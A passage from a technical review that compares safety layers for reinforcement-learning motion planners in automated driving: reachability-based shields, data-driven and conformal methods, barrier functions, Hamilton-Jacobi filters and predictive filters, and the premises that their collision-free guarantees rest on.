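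A constant input over the whole plan would often leave no safe action, so the shield can also divide the plan into segments with separate inputs. In the example, just two segments gave a larger reachable set than an input that varied quadratically with time.

### Driving with polynomial zonotopes

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the shield in 2,000 CommonRoad traffic scenarios, using SPOT to compute the areas that other vehicles could occupy. Each plan covered 0.8 seconds, and the car replanned every 0.4 seconds. The program computed 60 reachable sets in advance for different starting states, and during the drive it extracted the part that applied to the car's current state. Sixty were enough because the sets did not have to cover different positions and headings, which do not affect how a car responds to its controls.

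The shield reduced the trained agent's collisions from ten to zero and increased the number of scenarios in which it reached its goal from 1,907 to 1,926. At least nine of the 19 additional successes must have come from scenarios in which the agent had failed without colliding.

The agent had trained without the shield, which ran only at deployment. Wang and Althoff, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, attribute this to its set representations, which suit systems in general but are less efficient for automated driving. The optimisation took 0.17 seconds on average. That is fast enough for a car that replans every 0.4 seconds, but a million corrections during training would take about 47 hours.

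In the driving test, the guarantee also ended with the plan, because the shield did not restrict the plan's final state. Verification alone does not explain the lack of collisions in 2,000 scenarios, and the agent's good driving probably helped. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring each plan to end in a safe state, as Wang and Althoff later did.

The shield also ran on a real F1tenth car, a small racing robot with a laser scanner. The agent had trained without the shield in simulation, on four similar maps. On its own, it drove the car into an obstacle. With the shield, the car avoided the obstacle and reached the goal, and corrections took an average of 0.14 seconds on the car's computer. This shows that the method can run on modest hardware, but the test involved one course with nothing else moving.

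Kochdumper and colleagues compared the polynomial method directly with RTS, using the same trained drone agent in 100 tunnels. Both safety layers intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with the polynomial method, about 7% smaller than the 1.22 m/s with RTS. Because the simplified drone model was close to linear, the researchers expect a larger advantage for more strongly nonlinear systems.

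In another drone task, the path the agent had to follow ran partly through a forbidden area. The optimisation took 0.004 seconds, so the shield could run during training as well. The shielded agent never entered the forbidden area, and its training converged after 400,000 steps. An agent that received a penalty for entering the area needed two million steps and still entered it after training.

### When there is no model of the vehicle

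The methods described so far need equations of motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) uses recordings of the robot instead. Its Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer (BRSL) first records the robot responding to random commands in an empty space for 500 time steps.

For each step of a plan, BRSL fits a linear model to the recordings around the current state and action. It then enlarges the predicted set to allow for the model's largest deviations from the recordings, noise up to a known bound, and the gaps between recorded points.

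BRSL's allowance for the gaps depends on the Lipschitz constant and the covering radius. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the next state can change when the current state or action changes by one unit. The covering radius is the greatest distance from any possible state-action pair to the nearest recorded pair. BRSL adds half the product of the constant and the radius in each direction. If the constant is 1 and the radius is 0.2, the margin is 0.1 on each side. BRSL adds this margin again at every step, so the margin on each side can grow to about 1 over ten steps.

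Smaller margins require many more recordings. If a state and action together have six dimensions, halving the covering radius takes about 2⁶ = 64 times as many points. Selim and colleagues also estimate the Lipschitz constant from the recordings. They found 500 time steps sufficient in their experiments but did not establish how many a guarantee would require.

To correct an unsafe plan, BRSL calculates a number for each pair of reachable set and obstacle that is at most 1 if they overlap. It calculates how this number changes with each input and adjusts the inputs in small steps until the number exceeds 1. It then checks the whole plan again, including a braking manoeuvre at the end. If it finds no safe plan within one time step, the robot continues the previous one. Kochdumper and colleagues criticise having to recompute the reachable sets after every adjustment. The search also stops at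 a safe plan without trying to stay close to the original plan.

In simulation, a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot reached its goal in 57% of runs with BRSL and 52% with RTS, and had no collisions with either. Without a safety layer, it reached its goal in 42% of runs and collided in 48%. A drone reached its goal in 76% of runs with BRSL and 66% with RTS. BRSL was also faster on the drone, averaging 60 milliseconds per decision compared with 261 for RTS.

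A six-rotor drone flying in wind never collided when using BRSL, but collided in 2% of runs when using RTS. BRSL's data had been recorded in the same wind. RTS is proven to prevent collisions if its assumptions hold, so at least one of them must have failed. A plausible cause is wind that the tracking-error bound did not cover.

BRSL's guarantee likewise depends on its recordings matching the conditions of use. A car with recordings from dry roads would have no guarantee on ice. BRSL also checks only separate instants, ten per second in the two tasks with a goal. The drone reached 7.9 m/s, so it could move almost 80 centimetres between checks. All obstacles were stationary, and Selim and colleagues assume that the robot perceives them accurately.

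### Finding the closest action from data

A follow-up by Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control*, changes the correction to keep it close to the agent's choice. The method assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and input, with unknown coefficients and bounded noise. The safety layer computes the set of all coefficients that fit the recorded data and uses the whole set to make its prediction.

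Suppose a command of 1 moved a robot 1 metre in one time step, and noise could have changed this distance by up to 0.1 metres in either direction. The true effect of the command is then between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per unit. A command of 3 could move the robot 2.7 to 3.3 metres, or 2.6 to 3.4 metres once the layer allows for new noise.

An optimiser uses these sets to look for a plan that avoids the obstacles and whose first input is as close as possible to the agent's action. Later inputs don't need to match the agent's choices, since they serve only to show that the robot can still stop. The layer can also use new recordings if the robot or its surroundings change.

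In simulation, the Turtlebot reached its goal in 55% of runs with the layer and 38% without it. A drone reached its goal in 68% of runs with the layer and 46% without it. Neither robot collided when the layer was active, whereas the Turtlebot collided in 17% of runs without it. These figures do not show whether the closer corrections improved on BRSL, because the follow-up did not test the two layers side by side, and even the agents without a safety layer performed differently in the two papers.

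Assuming linear motion is a serious restriction. A wheeled robot moves in the direction it is facing, so the effect of a speed command depends on its heading, and a linear model with fixed coefficients cannot describe this exactly. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the Turtlebot, whose lack of collisions is an experimental result.

### Statistical guarantees

Data can also support a probabilistic guarantee, which requires no Lipschitz constant or noise bound. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a policy together with a neural network that predicts the next state. They verify the trained policy before deployment and do not correct its actions while it runs.

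The prediction network makes errors, so Ma and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide how much margin to add. In its basic form, the method compares predictions with 1,000 new trajectories and records the largest error in each. For a 90% target, the margin is the 901st smallest of these errors. One further trajectory from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of staying within the margin.

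A starting state passes verification if the predicted states, enlarged by the margin, stay out of the unsafe region at every step up to a chosen horizon. Ma and colleagues test 2,000 starting states. If a share p of them passes, they put the probability that a trajectory stays safe at no less than

(p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − ε) × (1 − δ).

Here N is the number of starting states tested, ε is the permitted share of trajectories outside the margin, and δ allows for an unlucky selection of starting states. With the paper's values of N = 2,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result is at most 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, even if every starting state passes.

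That would be far too low for a car, since the horizon in the experiments is a few dozen time steps. A smaller ε would raise the bound, but 1,000 calibration trajectories cannot support an ε much below 0.001. The theorem also assumes that the 90% figure holds for each starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction provides it only on average over the states drawn.

Ma and colleagues compared their method with five others in seven simulated settings, including lane following and drone flight. When balancing a pole on a cart, their policy kept a high verified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while no other method had a useful guarantee beyond 20. In some drone tasks, a competing method did equally well on safety only because the drone had learned to stay where it was, so safety figures mean little unless the reward is also reported.

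Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR*, apply probability to other road users instead. They predict the paths of surrounding vehicles, estimate the risk at each position on the road, and remove the high-risk positions from the ego vehicle's reachable set. They then project the learned trajectory onto the remaining area and use the result as the starting point for an optimiser. In simulated high-speed lane changes, the final trajectories stayed outside the high-risk areas. Because the method relies on predicted paths, it gives no hard guarantee.

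### Mapping the policy into the safe set

Masking avoids correcting actions, but the continuous version that Krasowski and colleagues proposed works only with axis-aligned boxes, which often fit the set of safe actions poorly. Suppose two inputs are safe whenever |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1. The safe actions form a diamond with an area of 2, but the largest such box inside it has an area of 1, so the mask would forbid half the safe actions.

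*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends continuous masking from boxes to more expressive sets and demonstrates it on four benchmarks. In some, the mask is a set of safe actions that changes with the state. It can also be a fixed set, such as the combinations of inputs that a power supply can support.

The diamond is a zonotope centred on zero with generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so a mapping of this kind can work by scaling the generators. The policy outputs two factors between −1 and 1, and the layer multiplies each generator by its factor and adds the results. The resulting action always lies inside the diamond. For example, factors of 0.8 and −0.5 give inputs of 0.15 and 0.65. The policy can still reach every safe action, and no output needs correcting.

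The hard part is computing the safe set before the policy acts. Kochdumper and colleagues note that safe continuous actions often form a complicated non-convex region. In their two-input example, an action is safe if it meets either of two conditions with curved boundaries, so a zonotope mask would have to fit inside the safe region and exclude some safe actions. On the road, the safety layer would have to compute such a set in every planning cycle, for actions with many more than two dimensions.

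A mask also guarantees safety only if every action it allows is safe. Some masks serve other purposes, such as excluding actions that are pointless for the task. These may speed up learning without making the agent safer.

The table compares the methods, with Wang and Althoff's layer for reference. Each hard guarantee depends on the assumptions of its method.

| Method | When it computes reachable sets | What it knows about the vehicle | Moving obstacles | Guarantee |
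|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Althoff | Online | Model | Yes | Hard, continues after the plan ends |
| RTS | Offline | Model, with a simulated error bound | Possible, not tested | Hard |
| Polynomial zonotopes | Offline in the driving test | Model, with bounded disturbances | Yes | Hard, until the plan ends in the driving test |
| BRSL | Online | Recordings | Possible, not tested | Hard |
| Data-driven predictive control | Online | Recordings, assuming linear motion | Possible, not tested | Hard |
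| Conformal reachability | Offline, after training | Recordings | Only if the learned model includes them | Probabilistic |
| Continuous masking | Before the policy chooses | Depends on how the safe set is computed | Depends on the safe set | Hard if the set contains only safe actions |

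## How does online reachability compare with barrier functions and other filters?

The methods described so far compute sets of future positions and check them for overlap. Other filters use a single function of the vehicle's current state, positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Checking an action then takes little computation, but engineers first have to find a suitable function.

### A barrier function for the motorway

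A control barrier function h(x) defines the safe region as all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. The filter permits an input if

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Far inside the safe region, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, and the vehicle can approach the boundary but not cross it.

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, built a motorway safety layer on this principle. The policy proposes an acceleration and a turning rate for the next 0.04 seconds. Both enter the equations of motion linearly, so each barrier function puts one linear limit on them. Together the limits can be written as Au ≤ b, where u contains the acceleration and turning rate. At every step, the layer recalculates A and b from the current state, then solves a quadratic program to find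 the permitted input closest to the proposal.

The most important function compares the gap to the car ahead with the safe distance. Wang sets the reaction time to zero and gives both cars the same braking limit a, so

h = gap + v_f²/(2a) − v²/(2a),

with v and v_f again the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead. If the layer assumes that the car ahead brakes at its limit, the barrier condition simplifies to

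acceleration ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so h equals the gap. With Wang's default γ of 3, the ego vehicle may hold its speed until the gap shrinks to 6.7 metres. At 5 metres it must brake at 2 m/s², and the required braking approaches the full 8 m/s² as the gap closes. To hold the same speed under the reachability layer, the vehicle needs a gap of 46 metres, including 6 for a reaction time that Wang's layer leaves out. The reachability layer has to approve two seconds of driving at once, whereas the barrier layer approves 0.04 seconds and can require harder braking at the next step.

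Other barrier functions cover the car behind, the speed limit, tyre grip and the edges of the lane. Steering does not immediately change the distance to an edge, so Wang limits the speed towards the edge to γ times the remaining distance and applies the barrier condition to that limit. At a distance of one metre, the limit is 3 m/s. If the next lane has no safe gap, the layer treats the lane marking as a wall.

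### When no input satisfies every limit

Another driver can make the limits impossible to meet. Suppose a car travelling at 16 m/s cuts in 4 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. With the same brakes as before, h is 4 + 16 − 25 = −5 metres, so the ego vehicle is outside the safe region. Wang raises γ to 25 there, to bring the vehicle back within one step. That would require h to rise by 5 metres in 0.04 seconds, which is impossible.

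The layer responds by relaxing its limits. For the car behind, it no longer requires the full safe distance, only that the cars do not touch. It also lets the optimiser reduce γ, with a penalty that grows with the size of the reduction. In the example, γ falls to zero and the ego vehicle brakes fully. If the other car holds its speed, the safe distance is restored after about 0.3 seconds. If that car also brakes fully, braking alone cannot prevent a collision.

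Wang's layer handles sideways motion less rigorously. It assumes a fixed steering behaviour for vehicles that merge illegally, a bound that Wang acknowledges is not formally correct. Wang argues that legal safety still holds because the bound applies only to drivers who are already breaking the rules. Agents trained with the layer caused no collisions in tests on recorded motorway traffic.

### A comparison over longer horizons

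Wang and Althoff tested the barrier layer on longer plans by giving it random actions in recorded motorway scenes, with horizons of 0.04, 0.4, 1.2, 2 and 4 seconds. They counted a run as unsafe if the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road, and counted collisions caused by others separately. The barrier layer's unsafe rate rose with the horizon. They repeated the test with the reachability layer at several horizons, and its unsafe rate was zero at each.

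This is good evidence against using Wang's barrier layer for long plans, but much weaker evidence against barrier functions in general. The limits in Au ≤ b depend on the vehicle's speed and heading, which the layer treats as constant during a step. To correct a longer plan, Wang and Althoff had to apply the limits to estimated future states. The layer also predicts only braking in lane, so it can miss lane changes. Wang and Althoff did not test a barrier layer with set-based prediction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the barrier method from that of the prediction.

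Wang designed both layers, so a careless implementation of the older one is unlikely. Still, a specialist in barrier functions would probably have chosen a version designed to look ahead. The reachability layer's result of zero is also close to what its design guarantees.

The importance of the result depends on whether the planner needs a long horizon. A filter that finishes within 0.04 seconds can work without a longer plan, but it then has no stored manoeuvre to fall back on if the computer fails.

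### Barrier functions that look ahead

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, agree that the usual barrier condition constrains only the next step, so a vehicle can reach a state where no input within its physical limits satisfies it. They instead choose a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill along the planned route, and define the barrier function h as the smallest safety margin at any point during that manoeuvre. While h is not negative, the filter always has at least one permitted input, the backup manoeuvre.

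Their filter represents each vehicle by its exact rectangular outline, which wastes less space than the three circles Wang and Althoff use. In a test on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles over 115 kilometres, the filtered policies caused no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'. This is the best recent evidence that a barrier method can be safe and quick in dense traffic.

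However, the proof assumes that all vehicles are automated, cooperate and share their states and routes without delay, so each vehicle can rely on the others to keep their own braking manoeuvres safe. Set-based prediction assumes only that other drivers respect physical limits and traffic rules, which suits roads shared with people much better.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use a backup manoeuvre. Barrier functions adjust the input gradually, while the other two methods switch between the policy and the backup. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the policy followed by the backup, and applies the backup at once if that sequence fails in simulation. Gatekeeper searches for the latest moment at which the vehicle could still switch safely, much as Pek and Althoff's fail-safe planner does.

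All three can be too cautious because their safety checks depend on the backup rather than on what the policy would do next. If the policy is about to steer around a stopped lorry and the backup can only brake, the filter may intervene even though the policy would have avoided the lorry. Wang and Althoff's end condition has the same weakness because it counts only braking.

A better backup reduces this caution. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a backup that quickly brings the system into a small region where a conventional controller provably keeps it safe. This backup doesn't need its own safety proof because the filter simulates it from the current state and relies on it only when the simulation stays safe and reaches that region.

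In tests of the method, a simulated drone with ten state variables had to follow a loop that rose above a three-metre ceiling. The drone never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 episodes, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The average position error was 0.59 metres, compared with 1.34 metres for a hand-designed backup. The guarantee requires exactly known dynamics. The tests included only fixed boundaries, so they do not show how well the method would work around other drivers.

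### A game against the worst case

Engineers have to find a barrier function or choose a backup manoeuvre, whereas Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes both the safe region and the best escape manoeuvre from the equations of motion. It treats driving as a game in which the ego vehicle tries to avoid failure states, such as collisions, and an opponent tries to push it towards them. The opponent can represent another driver or a disturbance such as wind.

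The value V(x) is the smallest distance to failure that occurs if both sides play as well as possible from state x. A program computes it backwards from the end of the horizon, using

V now = min{ℓ, max over u of min over w of V at the next step}.

Here ℓ is the current distance to failure, u is the ego vehicle's input and w is the opponent's. If V is positive, the ego vehicle can avoid failure whatever the opponent does.

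For two cars in one lane with equal brakes, the best move for both is to brake fully, and V is the gap that remains once they have stopped. If the ego vehicle is the faster car, V equals Wang's safe-distance function. V is harder to write down in more complicated situations.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) describes the usual filter, which leaves the planner's actions unchanged while the value function V is positive and applies the best escape manoeuvre when V reaches zero. The main argument for value functions is that no filter protecting against the same opponent could safely wait longer, because the opponent can force a failure once V drops below zero.

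The game also lets the ego vehicle respond to the opponent's actions. If another car might enter either of two lanes, the ego vehicle can sometimes wait to see which one it takes. Wang and Althoff's layer must instead find a single trajectory that avoids the other car whichever lane it enters.

V is hard to compute because the standard method stores it on a grid that covers every combination of state variables. For Borquez's small robot, whose state is only two position coordinates and a heading, the grid has 101 × 281 × 181 points, or about 5.1 million. For an ego vehicle and one other car, the state needs at least their relative position and heading and both speeds. With 100 values for each of these five quantities, the grid would have 10¹⁰ points. A second car would add four more quantities and raise the total to 10¹⁸. The program could handle each car separately, but the escape from one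 might lead into the other. Set-based prediction predicts road users one at a time, so its computing time grows only in proportion to their number.

A filter with an accurate value function can still fail if the computer updates the controls too rarely. Borquez simulated the robot driving among obstacles at 0.3 m/s, with updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. The robot could cross the boundary of the safe region between two updates, and the ordinary filter prevented collisions in only 5 to 11 of 100 runs, depending on the interval. Most overlaps with obstacles were only a few centimetres deep. Borquez then made the filter intervene in every state from which the robot could reach the unsafe region within one interval, which raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86. The remaining failures occurred because the value function still assumed continuous control.

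### Learning the value function

A neural network can approximate V from sampled states, without a grid. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one for a car with eight state variables. The network also receives the shape of the track ahead, the friction coefficient and the strength of possible disturbances, so engineers need not repeat the computation for every track and surface. While the car drives, the filter checks 129 candidate inputs against a barrier condition on V and, from those that satisfy it, chooses the one closest to the driver's command.

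Sahin and colleagues installed the filter in a full-size electric car and asked a professional driver to leave a marked corridor. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, at accelerations of up to about 1 g. In simulation, a controller left the corridor every time without the filter and never with it, even on 11 tracks that the network had not seen in training. These results cover driving at the limit of grip, where little evidence supports the simplified vehicle models in Wang and Althoff's layer.

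This approach loses the hard guarantee, however, because the network may classify an unsafe state as safe. Sahin and colleagues call their value function an "uncertified certificate". The filter also depends on a good estimate of friction. With a true coefficient of 0.92, violations occurred in 43% of simulated runs when the estimate was 0.2 too high and in 40% when it was 0.2 too low. The low estimate led to violations because the filter's overly cautious commands could themselves take the car out of the corridor. Excess caution in an over-approximated reachable set does not carry this danger. The tests included no other vehicles.

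A statistical guarantee can replace some of the lost assurance. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), the filter compares each predicted safety value with a new estimate one step later. If the predictions are too optimistic, the filter increases its margin and switches to the safe policy sooner. Over a long run, the share of predictions that are wrong by more than the margin approaches a chosen limit.

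In a simulated driving task, a filter with a 10% error limit averaged 20 unsafe steps per 1,000, compared with 140 for a filter with a fixed threshold. The average number of goals reached also fell, from 1.16 to 0.80. The guarantee applies to the network's own safety values, not to collisions, and it is far too loose for traffic. At 25 decisions per second, even a limit of one error in 1,000 would allow 90 errors an hour, though few might lead to a crash.

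### Searching for a safe plan at each step

A predictive safety filter searches at every step for a sequence of inputs that keeps the vehicle within all constraints and, in the standard form, brings it to a set of states known to be safe. The vehicle executes only the first input before the next search. This method needs neither a barrier function nor a value function for the whole state space. Wang and Althoff's layer has much the same structure, with reachability analysis supplying the constraints.

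Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, address a weakness of correcting a single proposed trajectory. A policy may assign probability to several manoeuvres, and the safe trajectory closest to the most probable one may make no progress. Their filter treats the policy's output as a probability distribution over trajectories and searches for a safe trajectory with high probability.

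One experiment compared two filters in a simulated car park with four possible goals. When a wall blocked the two goals that the policy initially preferred, the filter that followed only the most likely manoeuvre stopped safely but never reached a goal in 50 attempts. The new filter, with a two-second horizon, reached one every time. Without the wall, the two filters reached a goal in 50 and 49 of 50 attempts. Wang and Althoff's layer could get stuck in the same way as the first filter, because it also stays close to one proposal.

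No filtered car collided in the 100 scenarios, and each step took about 80 milliseconds on a desktop computer. However, all obstacles were stationary. The filter also does not require its plans to end in a safe state, so it cannot guarantee that a solution will exist at the next step.

### Which filter suits which task?

A barrier function is probably the better choice for adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. These tasks need only a few constraints, which engineers can write down as formulas, and the filter can correct each input as it arrives. Versions with a backup manoeuvre are probably also better for fleets of connected vehicles that can rely on one another to brake, and they suit robots with many state variables and fixed boundaries.

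A value function is most useful where intervening too early hurts performance and the problem has few state variables, such as when a single vehicle drives close to its grip limit on a closed track. With more variables, engineers have to use a learned approximation and accept a weaker guarantee. For parking and other slow manoeuvres around stationary obstacles, a predictive filter can use a realistic vehicle model and does not have to predict traffic.

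The case for online reachability is strongest in mixed traffic, where the number of road users keeps changing and drivers don't share their plans. It is also the natural choice for a policy that outputs a complete trajectory. Engineers can also combine it with the other methods. Wang suggested using reachability analysis to obtain a correct bound on sideways motion in the barrier layer, and a predictive filter could use set-based prediction for its moving obstacles.

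## What exactly is guaranteed, and what is not?

The safety layer guarantees that the ego vehicle never causes a collision, whatever the policy proposes, but only if certain premises about the vehicle, its sensors and other road users hold. Althoff and Dolan stated this restriction in 2014, when they guaranteed safety only for the uncertainties and behaviours in their model.

The guarantee does not depend on the policy, because the policy's proposed inputs appear only in the sum of squares that the optimiser minimises, not in the conditions on the vehicle's motion, the free space and the final state. A badly trained network can therefore make the layer choose an awkward trajectory, but not one that violates those conditions. The proposed inputs can still affect whether the layer finds a trajectory, because they shape the longitudinal solution, and the lateral problem may then have no solution.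 In that case, the vehicle keeps to its last verified plan.

Road tests alone could hardly provide comparable assurance. Pek and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving vehicle must cover 440 million kilometres to show, with 95% confidence, that it drives better than people do. A fleet of 100 vehicles would have to drive around the clock for 12.5 years, and start again after each major software change. Because the safety layer's guarantee holds for any policy, developers can retrain the policy without losing the guarantee. Pek and colleagues conclude that only the safety layer would need certification, not the planner that supplies the trajectories.

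If the ego vehicle causes a collision, at least one premise must have been false. Pek and Althoff see this as an advantage, because the operator could then show that another road user had broken the rules. But that conclusion follows only if investigators can rule out failures of the other premises, such as a missed detection or worn brakes.

### Legal safety and its rivals

No planner can guarantee absolute safety because, as Koschi and Althoff note, another driver can always rear-end the ego vehicle. Legal safety therefore requires only that the ego vehicle not cause a collision. If every road user met this standard, there would be no collisions.

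Passive safety requires the ego vehicle to be at rest when a collision occurs. It neither implies legal safety nor follows from it. If an inattentive driver runs into the ego vehicle from behind while it is travelling at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle satisfies legal safety but not passive safety. If it brakes to a standstill in the middle of a junction and a lorry with right of way hits it, it satisfies passive safety but not legal safety. Passive safety is a reasonable aim at low speeds, and Koschi and Althoff adopted it for their tests in a car park, but a stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard.

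Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, is closer to legal safety. It defines safe distances along and across the road, and how a car must brake when a distance becomes too short. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the promise of RSS as no accidents if all cars follow the rules. RSS uses the distances to decide who is responsible in particular driving situations. Set-based prediction instead computes where law-abiding drivers could go, and lets the planner choose any path that avoids those areas.

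Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on common-sense behaviour that real drivers may not show, and that it lacks a formal specification. The first objection also applies to their own method, which assumes lawful behaviour, although it can relax an assumption for a driver who violates it. The second objection is weaker since *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS for motion along the road and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that it prevents collisions. The proof also extends to code derived from the formal model. It does not cover sideways motion, so it excludes the lane changes that make motorway prediction difficult.

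### What has to be true

The guarantee depends on seven premises, and different people have to establish them.

| Premise | Who must establish it |
|---|---|
| The vehicle starts with a verified plan | The system, before it takes control |
| The layer knows about every relevant road user or covers hidden ones with phantoms | Developers of the sensors and maps |
| Measurement errors stay within known bounds | Developers of the sensors |
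| Other road users stay within the assumed limits and rules | Nobody can ensure this, but engineers choose the limits and the software watches for violations |
| The motion models contain the real behaviour of vehicles and people | Engineers, through conformance checking |
| The vehicle follows its plan within a known tolerance | Control engineers |
| A new plan, or a stored one, is ready in time | Software and hardware engineers |

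Wang and Althoff's formal problem statement requires only a collision-free starting state, which is too weak. A car travelling at 30 m/s one metre behind another has not collided, but it covers nine metres during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The guarantee therefore begins only once the layer has verified a first plan.

The premise about detection is also demanding. Koschi and Althoff's phantoms normally start at the edge of the field of view, so the prediction would miss a person stepping out of a doorway within the field of view. They suggest adding doors to the map as places where phantoms can emerge, but a fixed map can only include the doors of houses, not those of parked cars. Wang and Althoff's experiments do not test detection, because they take the positions of other vehicles from drone recordings.

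Hard bounds on measurement error are difficult to justify, since many sensor errors have no sharp limit. Suppose position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and the safety layer uses a bound of 10 centimetres. About 4.6% of measurements would then exceed the bound, which is about one every nine seconds if a new measurement arrives every 0.4 seconds. A bound of 25 centimetres would fail only about once in eight days of continuous driving, if the errors were independent and really followed the curve.

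Wang and Althoff allow for an error of 10 centimetres in the ego vehicle's position by enlarging the set of starting states for its reachable set. This can only give the optimiser more road to use, so it does not create a safety margin. If the vehicle is 10 centimetres further forward than measured, it may end up 10 centimetres inside an area that the safety layer was supposed to keep it out of. To prevent this, engineers would have to enlarge the obstacles or include the error in the prediction of other vehicles.

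All seven premises also depend on the software implementing the mathematics correctly. Pek and colleagues report that prototypes of their modules contain only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for companies to use tools that prove a program correct. Such a proof is realistic for a safety layer, but much less so for a large neural network.

### Does the model contain the real vehicle?

A model is reachset-conformant if, for every permitted starting state and input sequence, its reachable set contains the real system's at every time step. Because the model's reachable set is then an over-approximation, the real system is safe if the model is.

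Conformance checking tests this property against recordings. A single recorded trajectory that leaves the predicted sets refutes the model, but recordings can never prove it correct. In earlier tests that Koschi and Althoff cite, the predicted areas contained the paths of all 1,074 recorded vehicles. If those vehicles were a random sample of traffic, we could be 95% confident that the prediction fails for at most about one vehicle in 360. This is good evidence for the chosen limits, but it is far from certainty on a busy road.

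Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, show how to build such a model from data and how much confidence it deserves. They start with an ordinary model, add uncertain terms to its equations, and find the smallest uncertainties for which the reachable sets contain every measurement. The expected probability that the sets also contain a complete new test run is at least

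1 − p/(m + 1),

where p is the number of fitted parameters and m is the number of test runs. With six parameters and six runs, the bound is only 14%. To reach 99.9%, engineers would need 5,999 runs.

Lützow and colleagues demonstrated the method on a car brake in eight tests, at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded surfaces. They fitted the model to six tests, and its sets also contained the measurements from the other two. They acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests. The bound applies only to new tests that resemble the recorded ones, and all eight used the same brake pressure command. After a change such as a software update, engineers can enlarge the uncertainties by judgement, but they have no statistical guarantee until they collect new measurements.

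Lützow and colleagues prove that if the model of each component is conformant, so is the model that connects them. This should make conformance testing more manageable for a whole car, because suppliers can test brakes and steering separately. However, the combined model usually predicts larger sets than one fitted to the complete system.

Wang and Althoff call for conformance checking of their point-mass model with data from a real vehicle, but their own experiments are simulations. The model describes both the ego vehicle and other traffic. If it leaves out something another car can do, the ego vehicle may drive into that car, whereas leaving out something the ego vehicle can do only removes an option for the safety layer.

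The danger for the ego vehicle is a plan that the real car cannot carry out, especially when braking. Wang and Althoff assume that every vehicle can brake at 11.5 m/s², which is cautious for the car ahead but optimistic for the ego vehicle on a wet road. For an ego vehicle driving at 20 m/s behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the safe-distance formula gives a minimum gap of 19 metres. If both cars can brake at only 5 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 36 metres.

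### Infinitely many actions, and a one-sided test

The layer describes safe trajectories as a region instead of testing samples, so its guarantee covers infinitely many trajectories. Any trajectory the optimiser returns is safe if the premises hold.

Any solution the optimiser finds is safe, but a safe action may still exist when it finds none. Wang and Althoff attribute this to the convex set of end states, which is smaller than the true safe set. In the earlier example with a car approaching from behind at 25 m/s, an ego vehicle that ends its plan at 20 m/s needs a rear gap of 21.6 metres. The layer straightens the boundary and shifts it by 1.6 metres, so it requires 23.2 metres and rejects a plan that ends with a gap of 22 metres, even though that plan is safe.

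Other simplifications can also make the layer miss safe plans. It does not consider swerving to avoid a collision, covers the car with circles wider than the body, and fixes the speed before the steering. The layer found no longitudinal plan at the start of 16.48% of motorway scenes, but a careful driver may have been able to continue safely from many of these, so the figure does not measure how often real traffic is dangerous.

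### Between the time steps

The prediction covers whole time intervals, but Wang and Althoff's conditions on the ego vehicle apply only at steps 0.04 seconds apart. A complete proof must also cover the time between steps. The safety theorem of Pek and colleagues, for example, requires the ego vehicle's area to stay clear of all others at every moment.

For cars following one another, checking the gap only at discrete time steps causes little error if the steps are short. If the gap between two cars is not negative at two consecutive steps, Δt apart, and their relative acceleration never exceeds A, the gap can fall below zero in between by at most AΔt²/8. If one car brakes at 11.5 m/s² while the other accelerates at the same rate, A is 23 m/s². The error is then less than 5 millimetres with steps of 0.04 seconds, but could reach 18 centimetres with steps of 0.25 seconds.

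Sideways motion leaves a larger gap in the proof. At 20 m/s and the largest permitted heading difference, the car moves 80 centimetres forwards and 11 centimetres sideways in one step. It could be just behind a blocked area at one step and just beside it at the next, after cutting up to 11 centimetres off the corner. The vehicle outlines are probably generous enough to cover this, but the conditions in the optimisation problem do not guarantee it. Engineers could add a small margin or check the whole area that the car sweeps during each step.

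### "Infinite" time and "arbitrary" traffic

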